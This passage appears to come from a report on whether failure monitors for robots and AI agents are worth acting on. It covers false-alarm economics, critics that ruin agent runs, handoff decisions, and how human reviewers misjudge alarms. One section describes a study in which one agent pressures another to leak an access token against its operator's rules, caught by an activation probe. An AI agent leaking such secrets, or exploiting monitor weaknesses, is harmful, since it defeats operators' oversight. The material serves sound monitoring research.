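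Ordinary logs aren't enough either, because they don't show what would have happened if someone had taken a different action. In a simulator, researchers can return to the moment of the alarm and try each action in turn.

### Replaying a robot's failures

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues built RESCUE to do this for robots. They ran two vision-language-action models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, through 1,562 simulated attempts to handle objects, 262 of which failed. The simulator saved the complete state of the robot and its model every 8 or 10 steps. The team then restored saved states and ran the simulation forward from them repeatedly, producing 128,340 branches. The robot continued as before in some branches and first ran a fixed recovery routine in others. In that routine, it froze, sometimes lowered the arm and let go of the object, pulled back, and then returned control to the model. As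 a check, the team replayed 3,000 saved states, and every replay reproduced the robot's original movements exactly.

A state counted as recoverable if a cautious estimate of the robot's chance of finishing in the remaining time was at least 50%. Each attempt could last up to 220 steps. In the main test of OpenVLA-OFT, only 14 of 66 failed attempts contained a recoverable state if the robot just continued, and the last such state typically came around step 44. With the recovery routine, 33 of the 66 contained one, and the last typically came around step 64. An alarm at step 60 could therefore be too late if the robot just continued, but in time if the alarm triggered the recovery routine.

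The routine didn't always help. For π0.5, 25 of 55 failed attempts contained a recoverable state with either response. For a version of OpenVLA-OFT that the team deliberately weakened with random movement errors, the routine reduced the number from 50 of 51 to 43.

When the robot just continued, every monitor raised most of its alarms after the last state from which the robot could have recovered. But many attempts went wrong very early, so even alarms at random times would have been late in about 73% of the recoverable failures for OpenVLA-OFT. The late alarms are therefore weak evidence against the monitors.

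### The break-even false-alarm rate

Stopping an attempt early saves time even when it can no longer succeed. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated whether stopping early is worthwhile when every alarm makes the robot stop, reset and start again. They gave each reset a penalty of 1 and each step of running time a penalty of $c$.

Suppose a share $p$ of attempts fail after $T_f$ steps, and the monitor detects a share $d of these failures, on average at step $t_d$. A failed attempt ends in a reset and a fresh start whether or not the monitor catches it. The alarm therefore saves only the time the robot would have wasted after it, $c(T_f-t_d)$.

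A false alarm at step $t_{fa}$ interrupts an attempt that would have succeeded at step $T_s$. The robot avoids the remaining running time, but it has to pay for a reset and then for completing the task from the beginning, which costs $K$ on average. The loss is

$$1+K-c(T_s-t_{fa})$$

The monitor breaks even when its total savings equal its total losses. If $f$ is the false-alarm rate, this means

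$$p\,d\,c(T_f-t_d)=(1-p)\,f\,\bigl[1+K-c(T_s-t_{fa})\bigr]$$

Solving for $f$ gives the highest false-alarm rate that the robot can afford:

$$f^*=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{d\,c(T_f-t_d)}{1+K-c(T_s-t_{fa})}$$

All of these quantities except the value assigned to time come from ordinary logs. The table gives them for OpenVLA-OFT and the simple monitor that counts steps since the robot last made progress.

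| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Share of attempts that fail, $p$ | 13.72% |
| Share of failures detected, $d$ | 87.9% |
| Step at which failures end, $T_f$ | 220 |
| Average step of a correct alarm, $t_d$ | 133.0 |
| Average step of a false alarm, $t_{fa}$ | 61.9 |
| Step at which those attempts would have succeeded, $T_s$ | 116.0 |
| Cost per step, $c$ | 0.00103 |
| Cost of completing a task without the monitor, $K$ | 0.2972 |

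A correct alarm saves 87 steps, worth about 0.09 resets. A false alarm costs about 1.24 resets, so a single one cancels the savings from nearly 14 correct alarms. The break-even rate is

$$f^*=\frac{0.1372}{0.8628}\times\frac{0.879\times 0.0897}{1.241}\approx 1.01\%$$

The monitor's actual rate was 7.25%. In 1,000 attempts, about 121 correct alarms would save 11 resets and about 63 false ones would add 78. The net increase of 67 resets works out to 0.0835 for each of the roughly 800 tasks the robot completes (95% confidence interval 0.029 to 0.139). The robot would use 28% more resets per completed task than with no monitor. For π0.5, the break-even rate was 0.45% and the actual rate was 7.04%.

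Even if a detector caught every failure at the first step, the break-even false-alarm rate would be only 2.8% to 3.3% for OpenVLA-OFT and 2.0% to 2.4% for π0.5. A false-alarm rate of 5% would therefore result in a net loss with any detector.

These limits are so strict because a failure in this model wastes time but breaks nothing. Suppose each undetected failure also did damage equivalent to one reset, and a correct alarm always prevented that damage. The break-even rate for the real monitor would then rise from 1% to about 11%, and the monitor would be worth acting on. Damage of about 0.6 resets per failure would be enough to justify its actual false-alarm rate. For a safety monitor, the formula therefore has to include the harm that alarms prevent, since preventing harm is usually the main reason for having the monitor.

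### High detection scores and negative value

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also asked whether someone choosing a monitor in the usual ways would have avoided these. They judged 15 combinations of a monitor and a set of test attempts by five standard measures of detection and timing, and 61 of the 75 verdicts favoured the monitor. When they compared the losses from obeying each monitor with those from never intervening, obeying the monitor was better in none of the 15. The 90 verdicts overlap heavily, so they aren't independent tests.

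Part of the disagreement arose because every failure in the experiment was a timeout. A failed attempt always lasted 220 steps, so a monitor that only counted steps had an AUROC of 1.0 once the attempt was over. When the team compared only the early part of each attempt, the progress monitor's AUROC fell from 0.979 to 0.637.

A rule that used no sensors and stopped every OpenVLA-OFT attempt still running at step 168 did better than the progress monitor. It averaged only 0.004 more resets per task than never intervening, a difference that could be due to chance. Random alarms were easier to beat. Five of the 15 real combinations did better than random alarms raised at the same rate, but so did the progress monitor with its scores deliberately reversed, in all four sets of attempts.

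The verdict changed with conditions. Among the weakened robots, acting on alarms from a detector in the style of *SAFE* did better than never intervening in three of six tests. The largest gain was 0.043 resets per task, in a test where 34% of attempts failed. When more attempts fail, intervening can save more wasted time and interrupts fewer successes, so a higher false-alarm rate is tolerable. But the evidence is thin, because it comes from a pool of 150 attempts and no detector passed the stricter test that treated attempts at related tasks as dependent.

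Having alarms trigger the gentler recovery routine instead of a reset also shrank the losses by a factor of 3 to 13, but that still didn't establish a gain over never intervening for either of the main robots. The team then chose alarm thresholds to minimise losses directly. For five of eight combinations of monitor and response, the resulting threshold never raised an alarm in later tests, which amounts to switching the monitor off.

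The experiment ran entirely in simulation, whereas a real robot could damage itself or its surroundings, or take longer to recover. The team also assumed that a typical successful attempt was a tenth as burdensome as a reset, but using the progress monitor was still a net loss when they varied this from a twentieth to a half. They tried only one recovery routine, so a better one might make the same alarms worth acting on.

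### Corrections that ruin good runs

Software agents can perform worse when interrupted. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small language model as a critic that reads an agent's steps and predicts whether the agent will fail. The critic's AUROC was 0.94 on tasks it hadn't seen. When it predicted a chance of failure above 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again, or kept the action and added a warning.

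The team tested three agents on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. MiniMax-M2.1 answered 64% correctly without the critic and only 35% to 39% with it. Qwen-3-8B dropped from 57% to between 50% and 55%. GLM-4.7 scored 70% without the critic and lost at most 4 percentage points with it.

Suppose a share $p$ of runs fail without intervention. The intervention rescues a share $r$ of these and ruins a share $q$ of the rest. The success rate changes by

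$$p\,r-(1-p)\,q$$

which is positive only if

$$p>\frac{q}{r+q}$$

If an intervention ruins the same percentage of successful runs as it rescues of failing ones, it helps only when the agent would otherwise fail more than half the time.

Better predictions would not have helped much. With Qwen-3-8B, the success rate was 57% when the agent was left alone, 51% when the critic interrupted it, and 49% when it was interrupted equally often but at random steps. So the interruptions themselves caused most of the harm. Nearly all of the harm came from interruptions in the first two steps, when the agent often already had the right answer and then abandoned it. Even a perfect critic that intervened only in runs bound to fail would have raised the success rate by 4 to 8 points, while running each task twice and always picking the better result would have raised it by 7 to 11.

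On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks described in text, the agents usually failed, so the intervention had fewer successes to ruin. In a 50-task pilot with Qwen-3-8B, about 89% of runs failed, and the intervention rescued 12% of the failed runs and ruined 56% of the successful ones. At those rates, it would break even if about 82% of runs failed. The actual failure rate was higher, so Vasudev and colleagues predicted a gain. In the full test of 202 tasks, the best intervention raised the success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

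This is the study's only real prediction, because when $r$ and $q$ come from the same runs the formula is supposed to explain, it only restates those runs' results. The gain is also close to the smallest the test could detect. Agents vary from one run to the next, so some of the "rescued" and "ruined" runs would have changed outcome even without an intervention. A pilot should therefore include a second set of runs with the critic switched off, to measure how often that happens.

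### Predicting whether help will work

Help can't save every run that is likely to fail. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replayed agent runs on ALFWorld to the same point, then tried continuing, handing the task to an expert, and quitting. Success was worth 1, failure −1 and quitting 0, with small penalties for each step and each handoff. At points where the monitor's estimated risk of failure was above 70%, handing off was best in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%. Both kinds of case occurred at every level of risk, so no threshold on the risk score could separate them.

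Recalibrating a confidence score to make it more accurate as a probability cut its average calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006, but the decisions based on it were no better or worse than before. This kind of recalibration stretches or squeezes the scale without changing the order of the cases, so any group of cases that a threshold can select afterwards could already be selected by another threshold on the original score.

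Changing what the monitor learned to predict did help. Zhang and colleagues used the same inputs and the same kind of model to train one version to predict failure and another to predict how well a handoff would turn out. Average regret, relative to the best of the three branches, was 0.51 for the first version and 0.09 for the second.

They then tried a similar approach on 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 taking over after a handoff.

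| Policy | Tasks handed off | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Act on predicted failure | 48% | 37% |
| Act on the predicted results of each action | 35% | 45% |
| Hand off every task | 100% | 40% |

The second policy beat the first by 0.166 on the team's scale, but it beat quitting every task at the start by only 0.03. The first policy, which acted on predicted failure, therefore scored worse than not attempting the tasks at all. The experiment also doesn't separate the benefit of better handoffs from that of quitting at better times. On three other sets of tasks, the offline improvement was much smaller, and on one of them it could have been due to chance.

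When the response is a restart, the success rate of each attempt limits how much even a perfect monitor can add. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) analyses a single clean restart of the same task, and compares a perfect alarm with the better of two fixed policies, always continuing and always restarting. If each attempt succeeds half the time, the perfect alarm raises the success rate from 50% to 75%. If each attempt succeeds 95% of the time, or only 5%, the gain is less than 5 points, because at 95% few attempts fail and at 5% the restart usually fails too.

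A monitor can score well by recognising hard tasks, where a restart is least likely to work. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) therefore recommends comparing successful and failed runs of the same coding task, and judging each response by whether it fixes the failure. It also recommends giving every policy the same number of attempts, because otherwise a monitor that triggers retries can get credit for what a second attempt would have achieved anyway.

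Restarts can still save money. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) cites a system that restarts unpromising runs of coding agents and uses 14.6% to 20.4% fewer tokens, at a false-positive rate of 5%. That rate was too high for the robots. Relative to the time a failing run wastes, restarting software probably takes much less time than restarting a robot.

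### Reviewing one call or halting the agent

The harm an alarm does also depends on how much work the response interrupts. Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, tested a probe on conversations in which one AI agent pressed another to reveal a secret, such as an access token, that its operator had told it never to share. The pressured agent was the language model Qwen3-32B. Before each call to the model, the probe read the model's activations and estimated whether the coming output would reveal the secret.

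The probe caught 31 of 38 leaking calls (82%), but only 24% of its 129 flags were correct. In episodes where the agent refused throughout, it flagged 5.5% of calls. These episodes typically had 23 calls, and 30 of the 51 (59%) had at least one flag. If flags had occurred independently on 5% of calls, about 69% of the episodes would have had one. The actual share was lower because flags clustered in the same episodes. Halting the agent at the first flag would therefore be somewhat less disruptive than the call-level rate suggests, but it would still stop most of the agents that were behaving well. It would also have stopped the agent in 12 of the 19 episodes where nobody asked for the secret.

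Raghav also considered a stricter threshold that flagged only 2 of the 51 refusing episodes. It caught 10 of the 38 leaking episodes.

In the experiment, 38 of 89 episodes ended in a leak, presumably a far higher rate than a company would see in practice. The table shows what would happen in 1,000 episodes if 1 in 100 leaked, the others resembled the refusing episodes, and stopping a leak averted a loss of 200 units, as in the running example.

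| Response | Needless reviews or halts | Leaks stopped | Most that each can cost and still be worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review every flagged call | about 1,500 | 8.2 | 1.1 units |
| Halt at the first flag | about 582 | 8.7 | 3.0 units |
| Halt at the first flag, strict threshold | about 39 | 2.6 | 14 units |

At 1 unit each, reviews are barely worthwhile. Halting at the first flag is worthwhile only if a needless halt loses the company less than 3 units, which is unlikely if it throws away hours of work. With the strict threshold, halting can be worthwhile even if a needless halt loses much more, but about three-quarters of the leaks get through. The company could send ordinary flags to a reviewer and halt only on the highest scores.

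The strict threshold is probably less reliable than it looks in the table, because Raghav chose it using the test episodes. A strict threshold set on the probe's training episodes flagged 29% of refusing test episodes instead of about 5%. Adding a second automated check that read the same conversation didn't help. The best pairing caught 9 leaking episodes, compared with 10 for the probe alone. The earlier, more favourable estimate for a second check assumed that its errors would be independent of the probe's.

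Reviewers would also need to know the operator's rules, because the probe flagged nearly every disclosure that came right after the agent had read the secret, including disclosures the rules allowed. The secrets in these scenarios were exact strings, so a simple filter on the agent's output would have caught them all.

### A test protocol

A company can test a monitor and its response together in five steps.

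1. **Declare the response and its costs before the test.** The company should write down what happens after an alarm, how quickly, what a needless response costs, and what loss a timely one averts. It should also say whether the cost falls on a call, a run or a whole task, and count false alarms in the same unit.
2. **Measure error rates on held-out cases in each condition.** The company should use the threshold it will use in practice. One of the monitors that Gao tested had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of 38 dangerous cases at a threshold meant for 5% false alarms. Another had a false-alarm rate of 2.7% overall and 14.3% in tasks involving Slack, a messaging app. To be 95% confident that a threshold flags at most 5% of harmless tasks, a company needs at least 59 independent ones. With fewer, even a threshold at the highest score in the sample could easily have a true rate above 5%.
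3. **Measure what the response does.** If the company can save and restore a run, it can try the response and its alternatives from the same point. If it can't, it can withhold the response from a random share of alarms, using staged runs in a sealed environment when letting a real one continue would be too dangerous.
4. **Compare the result with simple policies.** These should include never acting, always acting, and random alarms at the same rate. Never acting and always acting show whether the monitor is worth having. Random alarms show how much of the result depends on choosing the right runs, but beating them isn't enough. A fixed timer is also worth trying where failures tend to run long.
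5. **Report the uncertainty in the value as well as in the error rates.** The usual method is to recalculate the value many times on random resamples of the test data, choosing the threshold afresh each time. Related cases should stay together. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues resampled whole groups of related tasks, the upper end of their interval for the progress monitor's loss doubled, from 0.139 to 0.279 resets.

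Suppose the second step tests the company's monitor in ordinary conditions on 60 staged dangerous runs and 3,000 harmless ones, and the monitor flags the usual 80% and 2% of them. If the pause always worked, the daily gain would be 1,392 units, give or take about 210. Suppose the company then lets the pause act on 12 of the staged runs, and it prevents the harm in 9. The estimated gain falls to about 992 units. With so few trials, the pause could plausibly work anywhere from 47% to 91% of the time, which puts the gain between about 540 and 1,250 units.

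The company should pause on ordinary alarms wherever the true value falls in that range, provided that needless pauses do no further harm. If it wants a more precise estimate, it should stage more dangerous runs and let the pause take effect in them, because labelling more harmless runs would barely narrow the range.

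## How people respond to weak and unsteady alarms

The company gains 1,392 units on an ordinary day only if someone acts on every alarm. If reviewers pause a random half of the flagged runs, the gain falls to 696 units, even though the monitor is just as accurate.

Over a longer period, which alarms reviewers ignore affects the result more than how many they ignore. When a fifth of runs happen under altered conditions, the monitor raises about 567 alarms per 10,000 runs.

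| Alarms that reviewers act on | Number per 10,000 runs | Gain (units) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 567 | 913 |
| A random half | 283 | 457 |
| Only those in ordinary conditions | 166 | 1,114 |
| Only those in altered conditions | 401 | −201 |

Reviewers who ignored 71% of the alarms could therefore do better than reviewers who obeyed them all, if they ignored the right ones. That requires judging how strong each alarm is and noticing when conditions change, and experiments suggest that people are not very good at either.

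### Misjudging the strength of evidence

People tend to treat weak evidence as stronger than it is and strong evidence as weaker than it is. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2025) report this pattern in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*. In their first experiment, 500 people recruited online saw one card from one of two equally likely decks. Participants knew how many diamonds and spades were in each deck, with more diamonds in one and more spades in the other. They then estimated the probability that the card came from a particular deck, and accurate answers raised their chance of a bonus.

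When the decks were almost identical, the average participant treated the card as more than twice as strong as it was, measuring strength by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. When the decks were very different, they treated it as about two-thirds as strong. The curve that Augenblick and colleagues fitted to the answers gives the ratio $R'$ that people seemed to perceive when the true ratio was $R$:

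$$\ln R'=0.88\,(\ln R)^{0.76}$$

The perceived and true ratios are equal at about 1.8. People read signals as twice as strong as they are only when the signals are close to worthless. On this curve, they read a ratio of 1.1 as 1.16, the altered alarm's 2.5 as 2.3, and the ordinary alarm's 40 as about 11, though the experiment tested ratios only up to about 20. Reading signals as too weak is the bigger problem for the company. A reviewer who knew that a pause requires a ratio of 5, but perceived ratios according to this curve, would wait until the true ratio was about 9.

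Augenblick and colleagues think this happens because people know which way a signal points but are unsure how much to change their beliefs, so they settle on a moderate change. They found the same pattern among 500 basketball fans, who overreacted to baskets in the first quarter and underreacted to those in the fourth. Prices in sports betting and stock options also tended to move too much when the outcome was far off and too little when it was close, so the pattern isn't limited to people solving puzzles for small bonuses. The theory applies only when people pay attention to the signal, so it doesn't cover an alarm that a tired reviewer never opens.

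The card experiments also used starting probabilities of 25% to 50%, whereas the company's is 0.1%. When the base rate is that low, neglecting it even slightly can outweigh the errors in judging the alarm. Suppose a reviewer gives the logarithm of the base-rate odds only 80% of its proper weight. Odds of 1 to 999 then feel like about 1 to 250, and an altered alarm seems to mean a 0.9% chance of danger instead of 0.25%. The reviewer would pause the run when they should let it continue. A follow-up experiment found modest neglect of base rates, but none of those rates was close to 1 in 1,000.

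According to Piccione and Rubinstein, in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, people don't recognise that two weak signals of a rare event can add up to strong evidence. Suppose two monitors that make errors independently both flag a run, each with a likelihood ratio of 2.5. Neither alarm justifies a pause on its own, but together they have a ratio of 6.25, which raises the chance of danger to 0.62%. A reviewer who averaged the two ratios would get 2.5 and let the run continue.

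Correcting for these errors with a single formula would be risky. *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* argues that people who neglect one feature of a signal will overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones, but that this pattern may not hold when they neglect several. An alarm's strength depends on the detection rate, the false-alarm rate and the current condition, and a reviewer might neglect any of them.

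### Misjudging whether conditions have changed

*Detecting Regime Shifts* (Massey and Wu, 2005) tested how well people notice a change, in three studies with 122 people recruited at the University of Chicago. A computer drew balls from an urn containing mostly red balls, and at some point it might switch permanently to one containing mostly blue balls. The screen always showed the two facts participants needed, which were the share of red balls in each urn (from 60% versus 40% up to 90% versus 10%) and the chance of a switch before each draw (from about 2% to 20%).

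In the first study, 40 people estimated the probability of a switch after each ball. Massey and Wu fitted a model to the answers and found that people distinguished too little between the settings. The true chance of a switch ranged from 2% to 20% across settings, but people behaved roughly as if it ranged from 3% to 10%. The likelihood ratio of a blue ball ranged from 1.5 to 9, and they behaved as if it ranged from about 2 to 5.5. Massey and Wu call this system neglect, because people respond to the signal and neglect the system that produced it.

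People overreact when signals are noisy and changes are rare, and underreact when signals are clear and changes are common. But this claim is relative. In the first study, people reacted too little to blue balls in 11 of the 12 settings. The raw answers also don't fit the model neatly. With the clearest signals and most frequent changes, a blue ball raised the median estimate by 11.6 percentage points instead of the correct 23.1. With the noisiest signals and rarest changes, it raised the estimate by 2.2 points instead of 5.6. The shortfall was larger in points with clear signals, but smaller as a share of the correct change.

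The other two studies are more convincing. In one, Massey and Wu chose sequences of balls so that the correct final answer was about the same in every setting. The 32 undergraduates still tended to give higher probabilities when signals were noisy and changes were rare. In the other, 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball. They should have started predicting blue once the chance of a switch passed 50%. They started at 11% on average with the noisiest signals and rarest changes, but waited until 90% with the clearest signals and most frequent changes.

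If reviewers behave like these students, a company with a noisy monitor and stable conditions should expect them to report changes that haven't happened. A company that updates its agents every week and has a good test for changes should expect reviewers to notice changes late. Either company would do better to let software, such as the CUSUM, judge whether something has changed.

### Is an aid worse than nothing below 70%?

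In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon proposed a well-known rule that an automated aid makes people perform worse if it is right less than about 70% of the time. They reviewed studies that compared people's performance with and without an imperfect aid, scored each comparison by whether the aid had significantly helped or hurt, and fitted a straight line to 35 scores from 16 studies. The line crossed from harm to benefit at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 77%.

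Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) repeated the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration in *Separation Management*. They used the size of each effect instead of its significance, and dropped studies that lacked a proper comparison. Their fitted line crossed from harm to benefit at 65% reliability, close to the original estimate, but the interval ran from 39% to 72%. Only 2 of their 12 studies had found any harm from an aid, and without those two there would have been no crossing point to estimate. Both came from the same research group and used similar tasks.

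Few of the participants were professionals doing their own jobs. Of the 34 comparisons, two involved certified air traffic controllers and two involved only pilots. Most of the rest involved students and other volunteers. The controllers did about as well with an aid that was right 67% of the time as with no aid, and significantly better with one that was right 75% of the time. This result is compatible with the rule but comes from a single study.

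A more basic problem is that the rule counts every correct silence as a success. By this measure, the company's monitor is 98% reliable in ordinary conditions and 80% reliable in altered ones. Both figures are above 70%, yet acting on alarms in altered conditions loses 1,003 units a day. If correct silences weren't counted, the monitor's reliability in ordinary conditions would be only about 4%. Rein and colleagues found the same problem when they assessed software that warns controllers of aircraft conflicts. The software passed their 65% mark when they counted all the correct silences and failed when they counted none.

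Two aids with the same reliability can also have very different effects. In one of the studies that found harm, students flew a simulated aircraft with aids that were right 60% of the time. One aid caught every problem but gave a false alarm in 80% of harmless cases, and students performed more than two standard deviations worse with it than with no aid. The other never gave a false alarm but caught only 20% of problems, and its effects were not statistically significant. The second study that found harm, which used pilots and students, showed no clear difference between the effects of false alarms and missed problems.

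In all these studies, people could see the raw information without the aid, so someone who gave the aid the right weight should have done no worse with it, apart from the attention it took. But *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* notes that people may keep relying on an aid that is right less than about 75% of the time, even when they would do better to ignore it.

### Steady automation and missed faults

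People can stay more alert when a monitor's reliability varies than when it is constant. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) had 24 adults play a flight simulation in a university laboratory. The participants tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while software monitored four gauges and corrected any faults it found. They also had to catch the faults the software missed.

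For one group, the software's detection rate stayed constant, at 87.5% for some people and 56.25% for others. For the other group, it alternated between those two rates every ten minutes. After the first 40 minutes, the alternating-rate group was catching more than 80% of the faults that the software missed. The constant-rate group still missed many more, with no significant difference between the high and low rates. When the software stopped working, the constant-rate group improved but didn't catch up.

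Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) report similar results for 40 people in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. When watching the gauges was their only task, people caught the faults the software missed very efficiently, whether or not its detection rate varied. So the problem seems to arise when people have other work to do, as most reviewers will.

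The alternating software caught about 72% of faults on average. If a person caught 80% of the faults it missed, the two together would catch about 94%. To match that, someone working with software that steadily caught 87.5% would have to catch 55% of the faults it missed.

Having people do some of the monitoring themselves is a better way to keep them alert than making the monitor erratic. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) found that people detected significantly more automation failures after doing the monitoring themselves for ten minutes. The company already audits a random sample of unflagged runs, and having reviewers do that audit might have a similar effect. But these experiments tested only how people respond to faults that software misses, and reviewers also have to deal with false alarms.

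### False alarms outside the laboratory

Alarm fatigue is the tendency to stop responding after too many false alarms. Rein and colleagues say that air traffic controllers generally consider the conflict software's false and nuisance alerts unacceptably frequent, and nurses at Michigan similarly complained about sepsis alerts. These complaints don't show that anyone ignored a real alarm, though.

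Tornado warnings are a better test because people's lives depend on how they respond, but the evidence is mixed. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that US tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false, after allowing for other differences. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed residents of the southeastern United States for *Cry Wolf Effect?* and found that a county's actual share of false warnings did not predict whether people took protective action.

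Casualty records don't show what people did when they heard the warning, and areas with many false warnings may be more dangerous in ways that the analysis missed. Surveys rely on what people say they do, and could miss a drop in response that is small but still large enough to cause extra deaths. So false warnings may well cause deaths, but people don't necessarily stop listening after a certain number of them.

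If fatigue does occur, it can cause much larger losses than the false alarms themselves. The company loses 1,003 units by acting on its monitor's alarms for a full day in altered conditions. If that day makes reviewers ignore a random half of the alarms for the next ten ordinary days, the company loses another 6,960 units, about seven times as much. Switching off the alarms as soon as conditions change would avoid both losses.

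### Changing what reviewers see

One possible remedy is to show the probability of danger with each alarm. The card experiment suggests that the company should show the final probability, not just the numbers needed to calculate it. Participants misjudged the evidence even though they could see the make-up of both decks. When the decks were identical and no calculation was necessary, 96% correctly answered 50%. This support is indirect, because no participant received a ready-made probability.

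The reviewer also needs to know the threshold above which a pause is worthwhile. A 3.9% chance of danger looks like a good reason to ignore an alarm unless the screen shows that the threshold is 0.5%. A reviewer who has to estimate the probability should do so before seeing the threshold, because at least one AI reviewer in Kudum and colleagues' experiment often gave the printed threshold as its estimate. The displayed figure also has to allow for uncertainty about the condition. If the company puts the chance of altered conditions at 20% before an alarm, the right figure is 1.3%, not 3.9%.

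Another remedy is to tell reviewers which condition holds, but a label saying "altered conditions" may change their behaviour much less than it should. Massey and Wu's participants could see the exact settings throughout and mostly failed to use them. In the first study, participants also learned after each sequence whether and when the switch had happened. They improved a little early on but continued to neglect the settings. The company could replace the label with an instruction, such as "do not pause on this alarm alone", or have the software hold back the alarms that aren't worth acting on, so that reviewers don't have to work out what the label implies.

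The company could also grade alarms by strength. The earlier monitor's harmless scores average 0 and its dangerous scores average 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. With the threshold at 1.8, it raises about 365 alarms a day, and acting on all of them gains 794 units. If reviewers have time for only half the alarms, choosing them at random gains 397 units. Choosing the half with the highest scores gains about 737 units, or 93% of the full amount.

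That calculation assumes that reviewers follow the grades. In the experiment with cards, the average participant treated stronger signals as stronger, which gives some reason to think reviewers would at least get the order right. But the average participant also understated the differences, so a reviewer might give the lowest grade too much time and the highest too little. Sorting the queue by grade would help. How far results from cards, urns and gauges carry over to someone reading an AI agent's logs is still a guess, and the company could find out by giving graded alarms to a random half of its reviewers.

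The grades should reflect the probability of danger, not the raw score. If the monitor's noise doubles, the likelihood ratio for a score of 3 falls from 55 to 2.7. A display that still marked that score as a strong alarm would lead reviewers to spend their limited time on runs they should leave alone.
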